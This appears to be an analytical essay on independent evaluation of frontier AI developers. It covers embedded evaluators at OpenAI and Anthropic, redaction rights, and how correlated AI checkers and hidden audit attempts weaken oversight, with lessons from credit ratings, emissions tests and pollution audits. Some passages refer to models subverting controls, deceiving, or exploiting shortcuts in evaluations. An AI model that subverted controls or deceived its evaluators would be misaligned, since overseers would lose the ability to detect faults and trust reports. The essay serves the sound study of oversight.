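Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to treating evaluators as staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" and says the company wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Anthropic gave the METR team equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture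 as evaluators, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

OpenAI announced its four partners, each with a separate task, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. METR is examining a single run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and it can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the evaluations OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and the exploitation of shortcuts.

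Goodfire's role differs from the others'. Its researchers study what happens inside models, and OpenAI's staff will use their findings to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If Goodfire works on OpenAI's behalf and under its control, the result would be a first-party check in the ISO/IEC vocabulary. The work could still make the models safer, but outsiders should give it less weight as independent evidence.

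### Who can join and who can talk

OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team before the pilot starts, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Some screening is sensible, because a careless or dishonest evaluator could leak a dangerous model. But a developer could also use a vague concern about confidentiality to keep out a persistent critic. A certification scheme could reduce that risk by requiring the developer to give written reasons for each rejection and letting the evaluator publish the number of rejections.

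Evaluators can also need approval to interview employees. Some OpenAI employees have advance permission to talk to Apollo, but if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing".

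Apollo also cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a team skipped a safety test to meet a launch date. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this, or it could check the records for the test. If OpenAI declines to confirm it and the records are outside Apollo's scope, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how that limits its conclusions.

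Such a rule is defensible, since an employee may be mistaken and a single remark is weak evidence. But it does the most harm where evaluators have the least access to records, because they have no other way to establish what they were told.

Employees also need to believe that talking is safe. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote that they feared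 OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. But even if OpenAI dismissed the three for good reasons, an employee who isn't sure what counts as a breach may say nothing to evaluators. A list of approved employees helps, because nobody should lose a job over an approved conversation, but it also lets the company choose whom evaluators hear from. Evaluators would do better with a written rule that protects any employee who answers their questions through a secure channel.

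### What developers can keep out of a report

The most informative case so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it did this because the details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster.

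That reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research at Anthropic might help a rival copy the methods, which would be bad for Anthropic and possibly for safety too. But the same details would also be the best evidence of danger, so a reader can't infer much from Anthropic's decision to hide the evidence about whether it was alarming.

The published conclusions are some evidence that Anthropic wasn't using redaction to suppress bad news. According to NPR, METR's report that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful models on its own. A company that wanted only praise would probably have fought harder over that finding.

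Still, readers of the report rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from the same evidence, but nobody outside can check, so METR's reasoning is a credence quality for most readers.

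The wording of OpenAI's redaction rights varies by auditor. It can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. This condition is valuable but may be hard to enforce, because a developer can usually find something confidential in an unfavourable finding.

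Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but OpenAI bars it from publishing any results about that model. This is broader than a redaction, which removes only part of a report. If Apollo is right that severe risks can arise during internal use, the public report could leave out the model that matters most.

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people outside the company's management will see them. The same committee handles disputes about access or redactions. Transluce must first raise a dispute with its contact at OpenAI, and can then go to executives and the committee. If that fails, it can approach the committee directly. The committee is independent of OpenAI's executives, but it is part of the foundation's board, and Transluce's terms do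 not include an outside arbitrator.

OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, would give labs time to fix problems before an assessment is published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible for a weakness that attackers could exploit, but the report should still describe the fault as the evaluators found it. A reader who sees only the repaired version can't judge how often the company's own checks fail.

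### Did OpenAI do what Altman promised?

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". He did so after Anthropic had made a similar promise and details of the Hugging Face attack had emerged.

The November pilot doesn't meet that description. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's access as "scoped". Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and considers the partners credible, but concludes that it falls short of the pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's promise.

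OpenAI has defended the programme mainly on other grounds. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive research tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. The six-week pilot could still be a first step towards the promise, since OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow it with broader access in early 2027, though they have not finalised the details.

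A second dispute began in early December, over whether OpenAI was providing even the access it had announced. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed by what looked to him like an attempt to influence decisions while discussions continued.

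Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and too little to assess the claims in Apollo's remit. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Chen's word "initial" leaves room for OpenAI to widen the access later, so it is too early to say how the dispute will end.

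The scope matters because of what Apollo has to assess. It is examining four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

An evaluator with access to one part of one model's training might be able to refute the first claim, because a single bad incentive would disprove it. The same access would do little to support the claim for the rest of training, and it would provide almost no evidence about the third claim, which requires records of how staff and systems use the models. The evaluator therefore couldn't justify a clean verdict on what they didn't see.

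### Why evaluators want to report refusals

Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo has similar rights, which it calls "meta-transparency". It can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, including the questions it could not assess.

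The right to report whether a developer granted or refused a request gives readers evidence about that developer. Suppose sound developers refuse a request for certain training records 20% of the time, to protect trade secrets, and unsound developers refuse 60% of the time. A reader who thinks a developer is 80% likely to be sound should lower that to about 57% after learning of a refusal, or raise it to about 89% after learning that the developer agreed, even before hearing what was in the records. If the evaluator can't report the developer's response, the reader's estimate stays at 80%.

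The evaluator's right to report refusals also gives the developer a reason to refuse less often. Without it, a developer can decline a difficult request without hurting its reputation, and readers may assume that the evaluator never asked or found nothing.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, such as evaluators' independence, access and freedom to report. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its own conditions in its final report. A reader could then see that OpenAI approved the staff and could request redactions, and that Transluce took no payment but used computing power and workspace that OpenAI provided.

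A common format would make evaluations easier to compare, since readers could look up the same conditions in each report. But "conducted under AEF-1" would not mean that a model is safe, because an evaluation that satisfies AEF-1 could still use poor tests or find that the model is dangerous. AEF-1 also sets only minimum conditions, which are less demanding than employee-like access.

Someone reading a redacted report should first look for a statement of whether its conclusions depend on the redacted evidence. If they don't, the redactions may hardly matter. Otherwise, the reader has to decide how far to trust the evaluator, and should look at how broad the developer's redaction rights were. When a report has no redactions and doesn't describe the terms the evaluator worked under, the reader can't tell whether the evaluator saw everything or agreed not to disclose what was missing.

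Access and candour aren't enough if the evaluator can't use them well. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests also matter, EconoTimes reported. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

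### Grading independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an auditor's independence on three scales instead of the usual yes or no. The scheme is for audits of AI agents, including audits in which another AI agent does some of the checking.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Shared AI components | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
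| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | A different model family, vendor and set of tools | Signed records that an outside witness can confirm nobody altered later |
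| 3 | An auditor whom a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No shared AI model, and a separate route to the data | Records from protected hardware or similar methods, which make fabrication detectable from the start |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, on the reasoning that someone seeking an undeserved pass needs only one weak point. For example, if a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the audited company's model to check that model's own reports, the audit gets 3 for control but 0 overall.

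The scale for shared components is the least familiar of the three. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss a given fault 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But two checkers built on the same model may miss the same faults. If each misses a fault with probability p and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, that is 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

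Out of 1,000 faults, the first checker misses 100. An independent second checker catches 90 of those, so 10 escape. A second checker that tends to miss the same faults as the first catches only 45, so 55 escape, even though it is just as good on its own.

More checkers of the same kind don't help much. In the simplest version of Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, about 53 of the 1,000 faults escape every related checker for the same reason. A third related checker reduces the number of faults that escape from 55 to about 53, and a hundredth makes almost no further difference. A third independent checker would reduce it from 10 to 1. The 53 is the worst case for that correlation, and extra checkers would do somewhat better under other assumptions.

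Buying models from different vendors may not remove the problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges would, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were rating text, so the figure for audits could be quite different. A person or an ordinary program could repeat the crucial checks without sharing the model's components, though even unrelated checkers can have trouble detecting the same faults.

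This matters for embedded evaluators because they have far more transcripts than they can read. If they used the developer's model to sort the transcripts, they could miss the same behaviour that the developer missed. OpenAI lets Transluce bring some of its own tools and evaluations, which should help to the extent that those tools don't depend on OpenAI's models.

The evidence scale separates how much an evaluator can see from whether someone could have changed what they see. An evaluator who can read all of a company's ordinary logs still gets only 1 for evidence if the company controls them. The score could rise to 2 if the developer sent an outside witness a digital fingerprint of each record soon after creating it. If anyone edited the record later, it would no longer match its fingerprint. The developer would have to start doing this before the auditors arrive, so a certifier should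 require it early.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that an internal team using an agent from the same model family as the system it audits would surface and report 5.9% of the missed faults that it could in principle see. An external firm with different AI components and tamper-proof records would surface between 77% and 90%, depending on the type of fault. These results depend on assumptions, such as a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds, and nobody has yet measured these rates in real audits.

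The paper acknowledges that taking the lowest grade has a weakness, because the three scales have no common unit. A 1 for control may be less serious than a 1 for evidence, and splitting one level into two could change the grade of an unchanged audit. A certificate should therefore show all three grades, not just the lowest.

The grades also don't measure how much of the system the evidence covers. If OpenAI gave Apollo perfectly secure records of one part of one model's training, the records could get the top grade for evidence and still reveal nothing about the rest. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to state whether the observation was complete, what it was drawn from and what was left out.

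## Preventing developers from shopping for a favourable verdict

Even when a developer gives an auditor full access and complete freedom to publish, the verdict may mislead people if the developer picked that auditor for being lenient or never released worse verdicts by other auditors. Economists studied both problems in credit ratings after 2007 and 2008, when many mortgage-based securities with the top rating, AAA, collapsed. A credit rating works much like a certificate, in that the issuer, the company selling a bond or similar investment, pays a rating agency to tell investors how likely the investment is to default.

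### Why a certifier might soften

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model an agency's decision in five steps:

1. The agency announces its fee.
2. It examines the investment and privately gets a signal, good or bad, that is usually right.
3. It proposes a rating to the issuer, which either pays the fee and publishes the rating or pays nothing and buries it.
4. The issuer sets a price, and investors decide how much to buy.
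5. The investment pays out or defaults.

Investors initially think an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. Some believe any rating they see, while the rest understand the agency's incentives.

An issuer never pays for a bad rating, because investors would offer less after seeing it. An agency that gets a bad signal can therefore earn its fee only by lying. Bolton and colleagues assume that after a default, investors can tell whether the agency lied and, if it did, ignore its later ratings. The agency lies if its fee exceeds e × p × ρ, where e is the chance that its signal is right, p is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and ρ is the value of its future business.

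Suppose the signal is right 90% of the time, a bad investment defaults half the time, and the agency's future business is worth $10 million. A lie costs the agency an average of 0.9 × 0.5 × $10 million = $4.5 million, so it tells the truth whenever the fee is smaller than that. Now suppose an AI auditor has the same future business at stake, but an unsound model causes a visible failure only 1% of the time. A lie then costs the auditor $90,000. Even the cheapest frontier audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would earn the auditor at least three times as much.

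An inflated rating is worth buying only because some investors believe it. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more inflation in boom times, when more investors are trusting and defaults are rarer. They also expect more for clients who bring an agency a lot of business. Twelve firms had arranged 80% of the subprime mortgage deals in a sample that American regulators examined. Frontier AI is even more concentrated, with only six companies in the White House accord, so an auditor that offended one of them could lose much of its market.

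An agency with no competitors can inflate its ratings too, because the client can refuse to pay for bad news. In Bolton and colleagues' model, competition does harm because the issuer can publish the better of two ratings and overcharge trusting investors. Two honest agencies therefore leave the market worse off than one, though still better off than a single dishonest agency would. These results depend on having enough trusting investors, which seems a fair assumption for a seal aimed at people who won't read the report.

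### How honest verdicts can mislead

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models a market in which every rating agency gives an honest estimate of an asset's quality, with some random error. The issuer looks at several estimates and publishes only the most favourable, so the published estimates are too high even though the agencies' estimates are right on average. Investors in the model don't allow for this selection.

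The bias from shopping for ratings grows with the disagreement among rating agencies. Agencies give nearly identical ratings to a simple asset, so the issuer gains little by shopping. Their ratings of a complex asset vary more, and the most favourable one can be far too generous. Shopping can therefore inflate ratings even if no agency lowers its standards, and additional agencies make the problem worse. AI models are complex and the methods for examining them are immature, so honest auditors are likely to disagree about them often.

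In the worked case from earlier sections, 90% of sound systems and 10% of unsound ones pass an honest test. If a developer can make five attempts and hide the failures, an unsound system fails all five with probability 0.9^5 = 0.59, so it passes at least once 41% of the time. Nearly every sound system passes at least once, so the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 2.4.

| Attempts allowed | Sound systems that pass at least once | Unsound systems that pass at least once | Likelihood ratio | Belief that a sealed system is sound (80% beforehand) |
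|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 9 | 97% |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | 5.2 | 95% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 27% | 3.7 | 94% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 41% | 2.4 | 91% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 65% | 1.5 | 86% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 88% | 1.1 | 82% |

The same five tests would be excellent evidence, with no extra work for the auditors, if the developer had to publish all the results. If a system had to pass at least three of the five, about 99.1% of sound systems would do so and only about 0.9% of unsound ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 116.

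A single disclosed failure cancels out a pass. A failure is nine times as likely for an unsound system as for a sound one, and a pass is nine times as likely for a sound one. A reader who learns of one failure and one pass should therefore return to the starting estimate of 80%.

These figures assume that the auditors' errors are independent. If every auditor used the same questions, and an unsound system passed because of a gap in them, it would pass every audit, and the developer would gain nothing from further attempts. Auditors with different methods catch more faults when they all report, but they also give a developer more chances of a lucky pass when it can hide the other results. The figures also assume that the system stays the same. A developer that repairs its system after a failure has earned the later pass, so a list of attempts needs to record which version each auditor examined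 and what changed between audits.

### Emissions tests in New York

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to carry them out. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests from 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could attract customers by being lenient but not by charging less.

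About 93% of the cars passed. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after the researchers adjusted for the cars' model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Because only 7% of cars failed, Bennett and colleagues calculate that one more competitor led a garage to pass about 1 in 100 of the cars that should have failed. The first competitor had roughly three times the average effect, and new garages responded more strongly to competition than established ones.

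The garages had good reason to worry about losing customers. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. A garage that lost an owner also lost the repair work, which came to over $2,200 a year for one popular car.

Several comparisons make it unlikely that areas with many garages simply had cleaner cars. Some garages tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a power company, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Competition also had no clear effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

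The most convincing comparison is between older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored faults before the test, but this also resets several indicators, which stay unset until someone has driven the car for a while. The trick was easier with cars from 1996 to 2000, which were allowed two unset indicators, than with later cars, which were allowed one. Each additional competitor raised the older cars' pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer cars' rate.

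The garages' locations were not random, so other differences between neighbourhoods could explain part of the result. The size of the effect may also differ for AI. A garage has many small customers, whereas an auditor of frontier models would have a few very large ones, which could make the pressure to please them much stronger. Competition may be less harmful where certifiers have strong reasons to protect their reputations, as in kosher food.

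### Hidden attempts on an AI leaderboard

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores. Developers want a high rank because it is a third party's verdict on their model, though it isn't a certificate.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model and then published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories in the period they studied. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

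"The Leaderboard Illusion" measures how much developers can gain on Chatbot Arena by testing several variants of a model and publishing only the best score. The researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. They also submitted two variants of a larger model that their own tests had rated about equally, and these scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The paper's simulations are less helpful because one passage reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and another reports about 50 points from 20.

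Arena replied that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that its rules for such tests had been public since March 2024. It objected that the simulated gains depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. By its own estimate, a developer would gain about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and this gain would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. It also pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical entries overlapped, so the difference between them was noise.

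The last point is correct, but a developer who chooses the best of many scores is exploiting that noise. The margins in the experiment were about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical models would score roughly 20 points too high by luck. Arena is right that fresh votes correct this, since a model that was lucky the first time will probably be less lucky the next.

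A certifier could use the same correction. Once the developer had chosen a version to certify, the certifier would run a new test and publish the result, whatever it was. An unsound system that had passed one of five hidden attempts would have only a 10% chance of passing again, so a pass on the new test would have a likelihood ratio of 9. The test would need new questions, because the developer could have used the earlier attempts to prepare.

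Fresh votes don't help when the variants really differ and the developer picks the one voters like best. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that Arena described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison 2025). Arena added the publicly released version separately and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated on 30 April 2026, still lets developers test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model partway through.

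But Arena's policy does address some of the problems. If Arena tested a model before release, it marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A developer that gives the public early access to a model on Arena must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score.

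Hidden tests are a large part of Arena's work. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models and more than 400 public models. Arena also has more money at stake than it did as an academic project. Its paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). If the developers it ranks are among the paying customers, it faces the same temptation as a rating agency to favour those who pay it.

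### Shopping for a narrow scope

A developer can get a favourable verdict even from a strict certifier by submitting only its best products. Suppose a company runs ten AI agents and knows from its own tests that two of them leak customers' data. It submits the other eight to the strictest certifier available, and all eight pass. Every certificate is accurate, but a customer who sees the seal on the company's website may assume it covers all ten agents.

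Stricter examination can reduce the false passes that result when developers choose a lenient certifier. It doesn't help when they choose a narrow scope, because the resulting passes are true but less relevant. To address this, the standard owner could set a minimum scope, such as every agent that handles customers' data. The certificate could also state how much of the company's activity it covers, for example eight of ten agents and 30% of all conversations.

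Developers can evade a minimum scope if its terms are poorly defined. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a company could describe its two leaky agents as ordinary software and leave them out. Developers can also narrow the scope midway through an audit, for instance by dropping tests of cyberattack abilities after seeing an alarming draft. Readers can detect this only if they know what the auditor originally agreed to examine.

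### Registering audits before they begin

A public register of audits would let readers count a developer's attempts at certification. Before starting work, the certifier would enter the developer's name, the system and version, the standard, the full scope and the date. It would later add the outcome and any change of scope. Since 2005, leading medical journals have similarly required researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients, so that they can't quietly drop a trial with a disappointing result.

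The certifier should make the entry, because an accreditor could suspend a certifier that left one out. A certificate without an entry made in advance would be invalid. This rule would also protect honest developers, because at present a developer that passed on its only attempt looks the same as one that passed on its fifth.

The register also needs to include abandoned audits. Otherwise a developer could cancel whenever a refusal looked likely, and readers would see only an audit that never ended. Cancellations can have innocent causes, such as the developer dropping the product or running out of money, so the certifier should report how much of the audit it had completed and whether it had found serious faults. A stricter scheme could copy Arena's rule for public models, under which a test that has started must finish. The developer would have to pay in advance, because otherwise it could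 end the audit by refusing to pay.

No register would capture all shopping. An issuer can informally ask several agencies what rating they would probably give, then hire the one that gives the most encouraging answer. Bolton and colleagues note that compulsory disclosure of ratings can't capture these conversations, and suggest that a regulator may need to audit the agencies. The practice was known before the crash. A president of Moody's, one of the three largest agencies, admitted that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

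Reviews before the formal audit, like AIUC's, make products safer, but a developer could get reviews from five firms and then hire the one that found the fewest problems. The register should include any review that uses the certifier's tests or leads to a prediction of the verdict.

Developers will also object that an entry could reveal an unreleased model to competitors. The certifier could register such a model under a code name and reveal the details when the developer releases it or after a year, whichever comes first. Without the one-year limit, a developer could hide a bad result by never releasing the version that failed.

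### Paying auditors whatever they find

In 2008 the three main rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge issuers before starting their analysis, regardless of the rating that followed. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agency's reason to lie, but an issuer can still keep a bad rating from being published. Adding compulsory disclosure to the model solves that problem too and produces the best outcome that the agencies' information allows.

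An auditor paid in advance has less reason to work hard. Suppose careful work is expensive and nobody can observe how careful a rating agency was. Bolton and colleagues show that an agency paid in advance would then do the minimum, and its ratings would be no better than coin tosses. Issuers would foresee this and stop hiring agencies. If auditors are paid in advance, someone therefore needs to check the quality of their work.

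Even when paid in advance, an auditor may soften its verdict to win next year's contract or to sell the developer other services. The New York garages had a similar incentive, since they charged a fixed price for the test but stood to lose years of repair work if they failed a car. A certification scheme would need to restrict consulting as well as set rules for the audit fee.

### Standard terms and limits on switching

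A developer that negotiates each contract separately can favour the auditor who asks for the least. OpenAI's agreements with its evaluators, for example, differ in duration, access and rights to publish. A certification scheme could require everyone to use one contract with the same minimum access, tests and right to report refusals, though auditors could ask for more.

The New York study suggests both the value and the limits of standard terms. All the garages had to follow the same legal procedure, but competition still made them more lenient with older cars, where the procedure left room for manipulation. The effect almost disappeared with newer cars, where the rules were tighter. AI certifiers could replace some of the auditor's judgement with fixed tests and pass marks. But a developer can train a model to pass a fixed test, and many important questions, such as whether managers really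 listen to the safety team, have no pass mark, so the auditor will still have a good deal of discretion.

Limits on switching would make that discretion harder to exploit. A scheme could require a developer to keep its certifier for three years unless it publishes a reason for leaving, and to give any new certifier the old one's complete file. The new certifier would know about faults that the developer might not disclose. The results for luxury cars give this idea some indirect support, since competition had no clear effect where customers were less likely to leave.

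However, a long contract can tie a developer to an incompetent certifier, and after three years the auditors may be too friendly with the people they examine. The certifier will also want the contract renewed, so the pressure to be lenient may return near the end of the term. And a developer can still look for a lenient certifier before it signs the first contract, unless someone else chooses the certifier, for example by random assignment.

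## Choosing who appoints and pays the auditor

In 2009, the Indian state of Gujarat tried random assignment in an experiment on pollution audits (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

From 1996, a court order required yearly audits of Gujarat's plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's pollution on three visits and sent a report to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules included safeguards that people now propose for AI. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

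Audit prices suggested that these safeguards weren't working. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and some people in the trade said a report could be bought for 10,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Comparing an AI certifier's fee with the cost of the tests could reveal the same problem.

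### The Gujarat experiment

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, the researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
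3. Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, which are independent repeats of part of an audit, on a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also back-checked some plants that remained under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up readings that would pass without attracting attention.

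Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system were false passes. The new system reduced false passes by about 80%.

These figures give a rough estimate of how informative the audits were. The back-checks found about 56% of readings within the limit and 44% above it. If auditors passed every reading within the limit, they must also have passed about 65% of those above it. A pass was therefore only weak evidence of compliance, since it was about 1.5 times as likely for a reading within the limit as for one above it. Under the new system, auditors passed about 12% of the readings above the limit, so the ratio rose to about 8 and a pass became fairly strong evidence.

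In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution under the new rules than under the old ones, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants probably cut the most because large violations were much more likely to be penalized, which made an honest audit report riskier for them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by a factor of less than one and a half.

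### Why the parts belong together

The researchers tested the four parts only together, so nobody knows how much of the 80% came from random assignment. The sample was too small to test each part separately.

Two comparisons offer some clues about the other parts. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that back-checks could happen there too. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else could have caused the changes.

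Economic reasoning also suggests that the parts depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, they could pick lenient ones even with a flat fee. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor, and an auditor could accept a higher fee without doing extra work. There would be no good reason to expect the same results from an AI scheme that copied only the random assignment.

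The experiment also provides little evidence about who should fund the pool, because the money was raised for the study. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though these figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution causes.

### After the experiment

Gujarat changed its pollution audit rules in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the plant nor the regulator can choose, and plants pay a fixed cost, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network that worked on the experiment. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new guidelines require someone to double-check auditors' work. Neither account mentions paying auditors for accuracy among the reforms.

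The later evidence is less encouraging. India's Comptroller and Auditor General, the government's auditor, examined audit reports on 26 industrial units from 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution, found mismatches between the auditors' air samples and the data from the regulator's inspections and continuous monitors. Only six audit reports estimated a plant's total emissions, and five of those did so incorrectly. The audit reports were not public.

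A mismatch is weaker evidence than a back-check because accurate readings from different days can differ. CAG also did not estimate the rate of false passes, so the review doesn't show that auditors went back to inventing data, though it does show that the regulator was neglecting the reports. The state had cut the regulator's posts from 728 to 505 in 2018, although the number of permits it had granted had more than tripled since 2008.

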